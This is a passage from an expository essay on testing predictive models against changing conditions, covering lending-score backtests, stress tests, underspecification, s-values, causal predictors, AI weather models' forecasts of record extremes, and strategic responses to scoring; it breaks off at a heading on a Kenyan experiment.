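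Researchers disagree about how to divide the earlier data. Teams usually hold back part of it, called a validation set, to choose the model's settings. They can hold back the latest months, to imitate predicting the future, or choose records at random. Cai and Ye (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, found on the *TabReD* datasets that random selection gave more accurate models for the later test period. They attribute this partly to time-ordered validation keeping the newest, most relevant records out of training. In contrast, *Beyond IID* found that validation that respected time or groups did better on average.

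The two findings may be compatible. The benchmark in *Beyond IID* usually divides the training period into eight blocks of time and holds out each block in turn. For conventional models, it averages the eight resulting models, seven of which have trained on the newest block. Both results suggest that the newest available records belong in training, but neither gives a reason to choose the final test set at random.

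*Beyond IID* also tested tabular foundation models, which are pretrained on many tables and can then make predictions from a new table's labelled rows without further training. Splitting the data by date did not in itself put them at a disadvantage. They fell behind on tables with more than 100,000 rows and in tests on unfamiliar groups, such as a new hospital. Some of the people who created the benchmark also helped build models that it ranks. The rankings compare models only with one another, so a model could come first and still lose much of its accuracy over time.

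### Stress tests

A backtest covers only the changes that occurred in the test period. In a stress test, a team can deliberately break one regularity by altering data or by selecting data in which it doesn't hold.

Altering test data works well for the dependencies on the list that concern inputs. The lender could recalculate past applicants' debts the way the credit bureau might count them in future, or blank out the bureau's data for a tenth of the applicants. The method works equally well for hand-written rules. If someone at the Boston hospital had changed the identifier for amiodarone in a test copy of the records, the thyroid reminders would have stopped in the test copy before they stopped in the live system.

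Selection suits entries about the population. Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, gave pretrained models survey records from outside the American South and had them predict whether Southerners vote. Another test, of elevated lead levels in children's blood, separated households by poverty. The paper reports that AUC fell by 0.003 to 0.060 across three datasets, with the largest losses on the poverty split, but it also mentions a few small gains, which is inconsistent with that range. On the third dataset, of home-equity loans, the models' AUCs ranged only from 0.70 to 0.74 on familiar data but differed more on the shifted data.

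Models that perform equally well on ordinary test data can react differently to a change. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2022), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trace many deployment failures to this problem. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different models with equally strong test performance.

A small example shows how this happens. Suppose the lender buys scores from two credit bureaus, and the two scores, x₁ and x₂, have always agreed. A model could use the combination

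w x₁ + (1 − w) x₂

with any weight w, and its predictions on past data would be the same. No random sample of those data can reveal which weight is better. If the second bureau then lowers all its scores by 40 points, the combination falls by 40(1 − w). That is nothing if w is 1, 20 points if w is 0.5 and 40 points if w is 0. The random numbers at the start of training may decide which of these models the lender gets.

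D'Amour and colleagues found evidence of underspecification in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing, genomics and clinical risk prediction from health records. Google Research's *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* notes that behaviour in deployment can vary even between training runs. Different types of model can diverge in the same way. In Lukas's test on Lending Club loans, a neural network and a set of decision trees had similar AUCs at training, but on later loans the network's AUC fell by 0.039 and the trees' by 0.020.

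To check for underspecification, a team can train the same model twenty times, changing only the random seed, and run every stress test on all twenty versions. If the ordinary scores agree within half a point but the scores on one stress test differ by ten points, the training data do not determine how the model responds to that stress. Picking the version with the best score on that test helps only against that stress. A more general remedy is to collect records in which the competing inputs disagree, such as applicants whom the two bureaus score differently.

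### How small a shift would overturn the result

Stress tests require someone to think of the change. Worst-case measures reverse the question: of all the shifts that would overturn a result, how small is the smallest? Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021), in *The s-value*, propose an answer for results that depend on whether some number θ is positive or negative, such as a lender's average profit per loan. If P₀ is the distribution that produced the data, then

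s = the largest value of exp(−D(P‖P₀)) among distributions P for which θ = 0

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average under P of the logarithm of the ratio of P's probabilities to P₀'s. It is zero if the two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. An s-value near 1 therefore means a tiny shift would reverse the result, and a value near 0 means only a very large shift would.

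When θ is the average of a quantity Z, the s-value is the minimum, over all numbers λ, of the average of exp(λZ) under P₀. Suppose 8% of the lender's loans default. As before, it earns $600 on each repaid loan and loses $5,000 on each default, so its average profit is 0.92 × 600 − 0.08 × 5,000 = $152 per loan. The s-value is the minimum of

0.92 exp(600λ) + 0.08 exp(−5,000λ)

which is 0.995. The profit is extremely fragile, because the default rate is already close to the break-even point of 10.7%. If the loans had collateral and each default cost only $500, the profit would disappear at a default rate of 54.5% and the s-value would be 0.48.

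Gupta and Rothenhäusler expect people to use s-values mainly for ranking, but they suggest treating any value above 0.6 as a warning. This threshold is fairly strict, since a bet that wins $1 nine times in ten and otherwise loses $1 has an s-value of exactly 0.6.

In a directional version, only one variable's distribution may change. Suppose that, as at launch, 20% of borrowers have irregular incomes and default 20% of the time, while the rest default 5% of the time. The lender makes an average of $320 on each steady earner and loses an average of $520 on each irregular one. If only the mix can change, the profit falls to zero when the irregular share reaches 38%, and the s-value is 0.917. The lender is safer against a change in the mix than against change in general. But this calculation holds each group's default rate fixed, so it leaves out the danger of layoffs. With the original mix,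 the profit also falls to zero if the default rate among steady earners rises from 5% to 8.4%.

The measure is seriously limited because it covers only distributions that reweight the existing data. If every loan in a small sample had been repaid, no reweighting could produce a loss and the s-value would be 0, which supposedly means perfect stability. The same weakness appears when Gupta and Rothenhäusler apply the measure to Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets with almost identical regression lines and p-values. In the fourth, the slope depends entirely on one point, since all the others have the same x. The s-value is still 0, because no reweighting can make the slope negative. A low s-value is therefore reassuring only if the data already include the kinds of problems the product may face.

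### Which part of the pattern usually changes

Changes in P(X) and changes in P(Y|X) call for different remedies, so it helps to know which harm model performance more on tabular data. Jiashuo Liu and colleagues studied this in "On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts" (2023), which introduced WhyShift, a benchmark covering seven shifts between places, periods or populations in five tabular datasets.

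*Week 2* (2025), a set of lecture slides from the website of Hongseok Namkoong, one of Liu's co-authors, gives the main result. A model's performance fell significantly in 169 pairs of populations, and in 80% of those pairs it fell mainly because P(Y|X) changed. The 80% figure covers only pairs where performance fell, in seven chosen settings, so it isn't an estimate for all shifts in tabular data. According to the slides, existing tabular benchmarks consist mainly of changes in P(X).

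Even so, the result is a reason for caution about reweighting the old records. Reweighting is the most convenient remedy because it takes little work and needs no new outcomes, but it works only while P(Y|X) is stable. When P(Y|X) has changed, the slides recommend collecting new outcomes or changing the inputs. In one of their examples, a model of employment built for West Virginia failed in Maryland because it didn't use education. Adding education might have helped, but collecting more records from West Virginia would not have.

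A change in P(Y|X) also makes a common rule of thumb less reliable, that the model that scores best on familiar data will also do best elsewhere. Loza and colleagues found the rule held broadly for tabular foundation models, but according to the slides, it holds only when changes in P(X) dominate. A lender that fears a recession should therefore compare models on records from the last recession, if it has any.

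Some researchers try to prepare for unknown changes with distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model to do well on the worst distribution within a certain distance of the old one. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, it did not do significantly better than ordinary training. The distance and the kind of shift are hard to choose, because the worst case used in training may be far more pessimistic than anything that happens, or may differ from it altogether.

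### Whether causal inputs are safer

If changes in P(Y|X) cause most of the harm, one might use only inputs whose relation to the outcome is unlikely to change. Causes of the outcome seem to be good candidates. Losing a job makes it harder to repay a loan, and presumably will continue to. Applying to several lenders in the same week is more often a symptom of money trouble than a cause of it. If a comparison website starts sending every customer's application to five lenders at once, multiple applications will no longer indicate money trouble.

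Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen turned this idea into a procedure in "Causal Inference by Using Invariant Prediction" (2016). It needs data from several environments, such as regions or years. For each set of inputs S, the analyst tests whether

P(Y | X_S) is the same in every environment

where X_S stands for the inputs in S. The procedure accepts an input as a cause only if it belongs to every set that passes. The rationale is that if S contains all the direct causes of Y, and the environments differ in ways that don't directly affect Y, the relation will be the same everywhere. A symptom will usually fail in at least one environment, provided the environments differ enough. Later methods apply the idea to images and text. Invariant risk minimisation, for example, looks for a way of representing the inputs such that one predictor is the best possible in every environment.

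The evidence for these methods has been disappointing. In "In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" (2020), Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz compared methods of this kind on seven image datasets. They found that carefully tuned ordinary training, which minimises the average error over all the data, did as well as the specialised methods.

Yao and colleagues extended the comparison to time by treating overlapping windows of years as environments. Most of the invariant methods showed no clear improvement over ordinary training. Models trained in the ordinary way classified 45.9% of research papers from later years correctly, compared with 35.8% for those trained with invariant risk minimisation. Invariant risk minimisation had a higher AUC for predicting deaths in hospital, at 76.2% against 72.9%, but the difference may have been chance, because the result for ordinary training had a standard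 deviation of nine points across three runs.

Those studies tested algorithms that search for stable patterns, and such an algorithm could fail even if causal inputs were safer. Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt tested the inputs more directly in "Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?" (2024). For 16 tabular tasks in areas such as health, employment and education, they used subject knowledge to pick the inputs that plausibly cause the outcome. They trained models in some domains and tested them in others. In every task, models that used all the inputs were more accurate than models that used only the causal ones, in both familiar and new domains. Restricting a model to causal inputs also did not reduce the drop in accuracy from familiar domains to new ones.

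A likely explanation is that the tables are missing variables, which also makes them prone to changes in P(Y|X). In theory, the relation is guaranteed to be stable only if S contains all the direct causes. When a cause is missing, a symptom of it can serve as a substitute. For example, if workers at a struggling company start applying to several lenders, their applications contain information about the coming layoffs that their job titles and incomes do not.

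Defenders of the causal approach can reply that its guarantee concerns the worst case, while these studies measured ordinary differences between places and periods. Suppose a model restricted to causes is right 80% of the time everywhere. A model with all the inputs is right 84% of the time in most new settings, but only 60% of the time where a symptom has changed its meaning. If such settings make up a share p of the total, the second model is more accurate on average as long as

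84 − 24p > 80

which means that p must be less than one in six. For a music recommender that would settle the matter. For a hospital alert, a fall to 60% might be unacceptable however rare it was. Nastl and Hardt's result suggests that settings of this kind are uncommon among existing differences between populations. It says less about deliberate changes, such as applicants learning which inputs raise their scores.

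Work from 2025 and 2026 has not settled the dispute. The 2025 slides object that invariant methods assume the same relation between inputs and outcome throughout the population, which may be false even within the training data. They recommend looking for groups in which the relation differs and perhaps modelling them separately. Holzinger and Colletti's results partly support the intuition behind the causal approach, because the networks that relied on sharp details of hair, clothing and faces lost the most accuracy as fashions changed. But those networks were still the most accurate on average in later years, much as Nastl and Hardt would have expected.

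Lukas favours using a few inputs chosen by experts, and reports that the performance of a regression with eight such inputs improved on later Lending Club loans, while that of more complex models got worse. Lukas doubts that algorithms can reliably discover causes in noisy areas such as medicine and finance, because the algorithms need more data than is usually available.

The lender should therefore test the effect of removing each doubtful input, as Sculley and colleagues advise, and use later data for the comparison. "Use only causes" is too strict a rule. If the number of recent applications adds only 0.002 to the AUC, the lender should probably drop it. If it adds 0.03, the lender might keep it, monitor how many applications a typical customer makes, and have a version of the score ready that doesn't use it.

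### What a pass leaves open

A product can pass all these tests and still fail soon after release, because the tests depend on past records and on the list of regularities. Past records may also contain less evidence than they seem to. If the years were independent, a regularity with a 26% chance of breaking each year would still last ten years about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.049), so a ten-year record without a break can't rule out a fairly high risk. Backtesting every month instead of every year would produce 120 scores, but they would still cover only ten years and perhaps one recession. Unprecedented weather is even harder to test for, because no past record contains an example.

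Past records also depend on the decisions people made at the time. The lender has no repayment records for applicants it refused. If it would approve some of them under the new score, the backtest can't show whether they would have repaid, however carefully the lender chose the dates. The lender could approve a small random sample of applicants like these and wait for the outcomes. If 15% of them default, the lender will lose an average of 0.15 × 5,000 − 0.85 × 600 = $240 per loan, so a sample of 200 will cost about $48,000.

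Finally, most of these tests score only the model, but the product also includes staff and fallback procedures. For example, testing how well each Waymo car recognised a dark traffic signal would not have revealed the queue for remote help in the San Francisco blackout. The lender could face a similar queue because its two loan officers can together review only 40 cases a day. If the bureau's data feed fails on a day with 200 applications, the officers will take a week to clear the backlog, even if no new cases arrive. A drill before release would show this. The lender could switch off the feed for an afternoon, send the applications to the officers, and count how many are still waiting at closing time.

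## Judging forecasts of physical conditions never seen before

No temporal backtest can include weather that has never happened, yet people need forecasts most when a heatwave or storm exceeds anything on record. Physical regularities have an advantage over behavioural ones here, because the laws that govern air, water and heat stay the same when conditions move outside the recorded range, whereas a lender's customers can change how they act. A model that has learned those laws, or something close to them, should cope with a hotter day than any in its training data, but one that has learned only what kind of weather usually follows what may fail. A team can't tell which kind of model it has from accuracy in ordinary weather.

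### The assumption of stationarity

Engineers have often avoided the problem by assuming stationarity, meaning that the probability of each outcome, such as a given depth of rain in a day, is the same every year. If that is true, old records give the right odds for the future. In "Stationarity Is Dead" (2008), the hydrologist P. C. D. Milly and colleagues argued that climate change had undermined this assumption, which water managers had long relied on, and that planners needed models whose probabilities change over time.

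An engineer may size a drain for the "100-year storm", a rainfall with a 1% chance of being exceeded in any year. American engineers usually take the figure from Atlas 14, a set of estimates by the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) that assumes the chance of extreme rainfall stays the same over time. Over a 50-year life, the drain has a 39% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) of meeting a bigger storm. If a warmer climate doubles the annual chance to 2%, that rises to 64%. NOAA has been preparing a successor, Atlas 15, which allows for trends in past rainfall and, in a second volume, for climate projections. It planned to publish the first estimates for the contiguous states in 2026, but drains sized with the old figures will be in the ground for decades.

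Weather forecasters face a similar problem over a few days instead of decades. Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, note that record-breaking weather now occurs much more often than it would in a stationary climate, so a model trained only on past weather has to extrapolate.

### What a weather model has learned

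A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into cells and solves the equations of motion step by step. Those equations also apply to conditions outside the historical record. The model still depends partly on the past, because it approximates processes too small for its grid, such as thunderstorms.

Most AI weather models are neural networks that predict the state of the atmosphere 6 to 24 hours ahead from its current state, then repeat the step from that prediction. They usually learn from about 40 years of ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. ERA5 comes from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which also runs the leading physics-based forecasts.

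One experiment suggests that such networks can be accurate without having learned all the physics. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained networks to run the weather backwards. The networks' reconstructions of the past were useful for 6.5 days, compared with 9.1 days for the matching forecasts. A physics-based simulation can't run backwards in this way because reversed friction and mixing magnify tiny errors until the calculation fails. The networks also lacked the butterfly effect, the very fast growth of tiny disturbances.

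Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace both oddities to training data that leave out small, fast processes. The network learns how those processes affect large-scale weather without simulating them. When the researchers ran Pangu-Weather, a model from the Chinese company Huawei, in steps of one hour instead of 24, small disturbances grew more realistically, but forecasts stayed useful for only 2.0 days instead of 9.3. Leaving out the detail evidently helps in familiar conditions. It may also make the model depend on those processes affecting large-scale weather as they did in the past, and in a hotter atmosphere thunderstorms could affect their surroundings differently.

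### A test on broken records

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) ran the first global test of how well AI models forecast unprecedented values. For each land grid cell outside Antarctica and each calendar month, they found the highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. They then collected the values from 2018 and 2020 that broke those records. There were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020. Heat and cold records would be about equally common in a stationary climate, so the five-to-one ratio shows how far conditions have changed. The counts exaggerate the number of separate events, because one heatwave can break records in thousands of neighbouring cells.

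The test compared HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast, with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, three deterministic AI models that give one value for each place and time. Over all of 2020, GraphCast and FuXi predicted temperature better than HRES at most lead times, and all three AI models predicted wind better. But for record-breaking conditions, HRES was more accurate at almost every lead time. The AI models predicted too few records, and their forecasts of heat records were too cool by an amount that grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken. Zhang and colleagues describe this as an implicit cap near the most extreme value in the training data.

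### Why a perfect forecast can look too cautious

Part of that pattern would appear even if the models had no cap. Suppose the local record is 41°C, and on Monday the available information makes five temperatures equally likely for Wednesday: 36, 38, 40, 42 and 44°C. The best forecast of the average is 40°C, and its errors cancel out over many such days.

If we count only the days that broke the record, temperatures reached 42 or 44°C, averaging 43°C, so the same forecast is on average 3°C too low. On the days that beat the record by more than 2°C, it is 4°C too low. The underprediction grows with the margin over the record, even though nothing is wrong with the forecast.

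Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, give the general result. Let Z be the temperature that occurs, μ its average given everything the forecaster knows, and u a threshold that Z may or may not exceed. Then

E[μ − Z | Z > u] = μ − E[Z | Z > u] < 0

Raising u either makes the difference more negative or leaves it unchanged. Developers often train deterministic models to minimise squared error, which teaches them to predict μ. One should therefore expect these models to underpredict by more as u rises, whether or not they can extrapolate.

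However, this selection effect doesn't explain why HRES did better. HRES is a single simulated outcome rather than an average. If its forecast were one of the five temperatures, chosen at random, it would also average 40°C on record-breaking days. Its root mean squared error on those days would be 4.2°C, compared with 3.2°C for a forecast that was always 40°C.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, argue that judging forecasts on observed records favours HRES because a single simulation doesn't shrink towards the average. This explanation seems incomplete. ECMWF also runs an ensemble, a set of physics-based forecasts from slightly different starting conditions. On the heat records of 2022, HRES was warmer than the ensemble's average in more than 80% of cases, whereas a run drawn at random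 from a symmetrical ensemble would be warmer about half the time. HRES's extra warmth either reflected real information about the records, perhaps from its finer grid, or came from errors it shared with the data used as the truth.

### Which record of the weather counts as the truth

There isn't a thermometer in every grid cell, so researchers usually check global forecasts against a reconstruction of the weather. Zhang and colleagues scored the main AI models against ERA5 and HRES against the analysis that supplies its own starting conditions. This is a common convention, meant to avoid penalising a model for differences between the two datasets. Van Velthoven and colleagues instead scored every model against both, on a coarser grid. Their results for forecasts two days ahead, on the heat and wind records that ERA5 shows for 2020, were as follows (root mean squared error, lower is better):

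| Records and reference | HRES | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather | FuXi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat, against ERA5 (°C) | 2.27 | 1.42 | 1.48 | 1.42 |
| Heat, against HRES's analysis (°C) | 0.87 | 1.40 | 1.42 | 1.49 |
| Wind, against ERA5 (m/s) | 1.35 | 1.59 | 1.60 | 1.50 |
| Wind, against HRES's analysis (m/s) | 1.16 | 1.51 | 1.53 | 1.43 |

Under the usual convention, which scores the models against different references, HRES clearly beats GraphCast on heat records, with an error of 0.87 compared with 1.42. When all models are scored against the same reference, the winner depends on which reference is used. The same is true for cold records. On wind, HRES had the smallest error with either reference, so the case against the deterministic models is stronger there.

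Zhang and colleagues had anticipated some of these objections. They tested a version of GraphCast given extra training on HRES's analysis, and used that analysis as the reference for both models. To remove the selection effect, they also selected cases in which both models had forecast a record, whether or not one occurred. HRES did better each time. But the reference was still HRES's own analysis, and when Van Velthoven and colleagues selected heat records based on the forecasts, the ranking again reversed when the reference changed.

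ERA5 and HRES's analysis often disagree about whether a record occurred. On the coarse grid, ERA5 shows 7,754 heat records in 2020 and HRES's analysis shows 4,102, but only 2,548 appear in both. A team needs to know whether its reference data can identify records before it tests whether a model can predict them.

### Comparing forecasts of probability

A city deciding whether to open cooling centres needs to know the risk of extreme heat as well as the average forecast. In the five-temperature example, there is a 40% chance that the record will be broken, but a forecast of the average, 40°C, does not show this. A deterministic model is therefore a poor basis for warnings, even if it has learned everything it could. A probabilistic model can show the risk because it produces an ensemble of forecasts.

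Wessel and colleagues compared two such AI models with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on heat over land in 2022. Between 39% and 45% of heat records, depending on the lead time, were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for Google DeepMind's WeatherNext 2. In London in July 2022, the observed temperature exceeded every member of the physics-based ensemble even in the forecast made 12 hours ahead, while the AI ensembles gave temperatures near the observed one a substantial probability.

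WeatherNext 2 had 64 ensemble members and the physics-based ensemble had 50, which gave WeatherNext 2 slightly more chances to reach an extreme value. More importantly, a simple statistical correction that adjusts the average and spread to match past errors reduced the physics-based ensemble's miss rate to 9–16%. Much of the original gap therefore came from a known fault, too narrow a spread, which weather services already correct for. The corrected ensemble missed fewer records but raised more false alarms, predicting records about 1.4 times as often as they occurred.

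A fair score must therefore count both. Van Velthoven and colleagues used one that looks only at the part of the forecast beyond a threshold u but includes every day in the average:

score = ∫ᵤ^∞ [F(z) − 1{x ≤ z}]² dz

F(z) is the forecast probability that the temperature will be at most z, and x is the temperature that occurs. The term 1{x ≤ z} equals 1 if x is at most z and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. With u at the record of 41°C, three forecasters would receive these scores:

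| Forecast | Day reaching 44°C | Day reaching 42°C | Day below the record | Average, record days only | Average, all days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five temperatures equally likely | 1.64 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 1.04 | 0.56 |
| Always 40°C | 3.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| Always 44°C | 0.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 2.20 |

The forecaster who always predicts 44°C scores slightly better than the one who gives the true probabilities if only record days are counted, but much worse if all days are counted. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma.

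By this score, all four AI ensembles that Van Velthoven and colleagues tested beat the physics-based ensemble on temperature records in 2022, with ERA5 as the reference. Two days ahead, they were 18–34% better for heat and 34–41% better for cold, and the improvement shrank at longer lead times. The study also set thresholds beyond the record, in units of s, the year-to-year standard deviation of the monthly extremes at that place. At 2s beyond the record, the improvement for heat was 55–62%. For wind, three of the models were 16–19% better at the record itself, and the fourth, a small version of GenCast, was 29% worse. Ten days ahead and 2s beyond the record, two of those three, including WeatherNext 2, had lost their advantage for wind.

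The AI models' large gain on extreme heat gives little evidence about how well they predict the rare days themselves. Only 28 combinations of grid cell and time went that far beyond the heat record, and several may belong to the same heatwave. Most of the gain came from avoiding false alarms on days when nothing extreme happened, which is a real achievement. The physics-based ensemble had predicted heat this extreme about eight times as often as it occurred in ERA5, perhaps partly because the climate it simulates differs from ERA5's.

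The choice of reference data also affects comparisons between ensembles. Wessel and colleagues found a clear AI advantage against HRES's analysis but mixed results against ERA5. They then used readings from 5,778 weather stations, the most independent of the three references. WeatherNext 2's forecasts of whether a record would be broken were 10–19% better than the physics-based ensemble's. The AI ensembles missed 50–52% of station records entirely, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based ensemble. The AI advantage was much smaller here than in the headline comparison.

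In a November 2026 review of 73 published papers, Messori and colleagues still conclude that physics-based models are ahead on record-breaking events. Their review excluded preprints, so it doesn't include either October study, and nearly all the record-event evaluations it covers used deterministic models. For heat, the newer evidence seems stronger, because it comes from comparing forecasts of the same kind and counting false alarms. But both October studies cover a single year, and neither tests rainfall.

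### Removing the strongest storms from the training data

Record temperatures in individual grid cells are an imperfect test of extrapolation, because a temperature that is new in one place may be common in another. A more direct test is to leave a whole class of events out of a model's training data and see whether the model can predict them.

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, trained a deterministic model called FourCastNet without any samples in which sea-level air pressure fell below 988 hectopascals anywhere in the tropics. This removed roughly all Category 3 to 5 cyclones and a quarter of the data. For a control version, they removed the same amount of data at random but kept the strong storms. They trained each version five times from different random starting points and tested them on 20 Category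 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

The versions were about equally good at predicting global weather and the paths of cyclones. But the version trained without strong cyclones couldn't predict them. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, almost all the control version's forecasts reached the Category 5 range, below 970 hectopascals, while the other version's forecasts stayed above 980 for five days. When that version started from a storm stronger than any in its training data, it predicted that the storm would weaken. The selection effect can't explain this difference, because both versions were tested on the same storms.

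A version whose training data lacked only the strong cyclones of the western Pacific could still predict intense ones there, apparently because the data included similar storms in other oceans. For 3 of 13 storms, it did about as well as the fully trained version. But storms in the middle latitudes, which have equally low pressure but form in a different way, didn't help with predicting tropical cyclones.

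In April 2024, Dubai Airport received 144 mm of rain in a day, about a year and a half's worth, according to Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier in *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*. The storm brought about twice the largest rainfall in the training data for the region, but GraphCast and AIFS, ECMWF's own AI model, forecast it up to eight days ahead. Similar storms in the training data from other regions may explain this success. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) give this explanation in *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*, and call the ability to use such storms "translocation".

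The cyclone experiment used one older model, so its results may not carry over unchanged to the models of 2026. It also removed far more than is missing from real training data, which include strong cyclones. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested newer ensembles on real storms. For about 90% of 41 cyclones in 2025, FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, gave better probabilities for the storm's location than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. But FGN's peak winds were too weak in the first days of the forecast, while the physics-based ensemble's stayed within 10% of the reference.

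The winds may be too weak because of the training data rather than a failure to extrapolate. ERA5 underestimates the strongest winds in cyclones, and the storms FGN predicted were close to ERA5's in strength even after FGN was trained further on HRES's analysis. If so, adding more such storms to the training data wouldn't help, but better measurements of their winds might.

Some evidence also suggests that the newer models preserve physical relationships in extreme conditions. In real cyclones, lower pressure goes with stronger wind. The rank correlation between the two was −0.83 in FGN's forecasts and −0.88 in HRES's analysis, although FGN's training had scored each variable separately. FourCastNet did worse on a stricter check. Within about 200 km of a cyclone's centre, its winds didn't balance the pressure differences as physics requires, even in the version trained on every storm. A correlation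 is easier to reproduce than an exact balance, so these results don't show that FGN has learned the laws of motion.

### How to evaluate a forecast before relying on it

A city that wants to use a forecast to trigger heat alerts should set its danger thresholds before looking at the test results. Otherwise it could choose, perhaps unintentionally, the threshold that makes its preferred model look best. Some thresholds should be above the local record, such as the temperature at which hospital cooling systems would fail. The city should then score the forecasts on every summer day, not only on well-known hot days.

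How much a miss matters compared with a false alarm depends on the city's costs. Say an alert costs $200,000 and prevents $2 million of harm if the dangerous heat arrives. The alert is worthwhile whenever the probability of dangerous heat exceeds 10%. Over ten summers with ten dangerous days, model A might trigger 30 alerts and catch nine of the days, while model B triggers 12 and catches seven. Model A's 30 alerts and one missed day would cost $8 million, and model B's 12 alerts and three missed days would cost $8.4 million. If an alert cost $300,000, A would cost $11 million and B only $9.6 million. Messori and colleagues describe a study of real forecasts with a similar result, in which HRES was more valuable where protection was cheap compared with the loss, and AIFS where it was expensive.

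A fair comparison sets ensembles against ensembles, with the same starting conditions and reference data, and gives each the statistical correction it would receive in use. For a city, the natural reference is its own weather stations. If the ranking changes when ERA5 replaces the station readings, the city should treat the models as roughly tied. It should also count separate heatwaves instead of hours or grid cells, because fifty record-breaking hours in one July week are closer to one piece of evidence than to fifty.

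If the city trains its own model, such as one that predicts ambulance calls from temperature, it can also use the method of the cyclone experiment by leaving the hottest summers out of the training data and then testing the model on them. A company that buys forecasts usually can't retrain the model, but it can ask whether the training data contain similar events anywhere in the world. They probably do for a heatwave in a mild coastal city, but not for a storm stronger than any on Earth in the past 40 years.

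The evidence will still be thin for some hazards, such as record winds several days ahead, the peak strength of cyclones and extreme rainfall. For these it makes sense to run a physics-based forecast alongside the AI one, as Zhang and colleagues recommend, and to have a human forecaster review any large disagreement. Combining the two can also improve both. Messori and colleagues report that, for the July 2023 floods in northern China, a regional physics-based model usefully predicted 400 mm of rain 8.5 days ahead when Pangu-Weather supplied the surrounding weather, compared with three days ahead when a global physics-based model supplied it.

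WeatherNext 2 and ECMWF's ensemble are less independent than they seem, because both start from ECMWF's analysis of current conditions. If that analysis is wrong over the ocean where a storm is forming, both forecasts may be wrong in the same way, and their agreement would be falsely reassuring. Comparing the latest analysis with station, ship and satellite readings takes little effort and can reveal such an error before anyone acts on the forecast.

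## Allowing for people who change their behaviour

People may act differently once a score or forecast affects them, whereas the atmosphere behaves the same way whatever the forecast. Such changes in behaviour can break a social regularity in three ways. People can respond to the product, as when loan applicants learn what raises a credit score. The product can alter the outcome it predicts, as when a high interest rate makes a borrower more likely to default. And a new tool can change what a signal means, as language models did for cover letters.

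### The Lucas critique and Goodhart's law

Economists met this problem in the 1970s, when governments were choosing policies with statistical models of past behaviour. In "Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique" (1976), Robert Lucas wrote such models in the form

yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, εₜ)

Here y is the state of the economy, x is policy, ε is chance, and θ is the parameters fitted to past data. Analysts compared policies by changing x and keeping θ fixed. Lucas objected that θ summarises the decisions of people who take policy into account, so it should be written θ(λ), where λ describes the policy in force. He concluded that "any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models". Suppose a government starts granting a tax credit for new machinery in every recession. Firms may then postpone purchases when they expect a recession, which they had no reason to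 do in the years the data cover.

Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, had made a similar point about monetary policy in 1975. He wrote that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for ...". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later paraphrased this in the more familiar form, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

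The Lucas critique goes beyond the warning in Goodhart's law by suggesting a remedy, which is to estimate something that stays the same when the policy changes. For a credit score, that might be how much effort applicants need to alter each input. Neither idea implies that every prediction will fail. If a lender scored applicants but never acted on the scores, for example, applicants would have no reason to change their behaviour.

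### A game between the lender and its applicants

Computer scientists call the problem strategic classification, after a 2016 paper by Moritz Hardt and colleagues. They treat it as a game in which the lender moves first by choosing a rule. An applicant whose unaltered inputs are x then submits the inputs x′ that maximise

u(x′) − c(x′, x)

where u is the value to the applicant of the decision the rule gives for x′, and c is the cost of changing x to x′. The lender's best rule is the one that makes the fewest errors after applicants have responded.

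Suppose a lender wants to approve applicants whose true score is at least 60 out of 100. A loan is worth $300 to an applicant, and each extra point costs $30 in fees and effort. Applicants will pay for up to ten points, so a cut-off of 60 lets in everyone with a true score of 50 or more. If the lender raises the cut-off to 70, it approves exactly the people it wants. This is wasteful, though, because applicants with true scores between 60 and 70 must now pay for extra points even though they already meet the lender's standard.

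It also fails if applicants differ in how easily they can raise their scores. If half of them know a trick that halves the cost, they can gain 20 points and pass with a true score of 50, while the others need 60 and anyone unwilling to change anything needs 70. No cut-off can fix this, because the score now measures skill at raising scores as well as creditworthiness. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) makes the more general point that the standard theory is brittle, since its stable solutions exist only if everybody responds perfectly. The lender also has to know the applicants' costs. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2024), in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, prove that for many kinds of cost, a small error in the estimate can in the worst case make the rule useless. Typical cases may be much milder, but the result is a good reason to measure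 the costs instead of guessing.

### The Kenyan experiment

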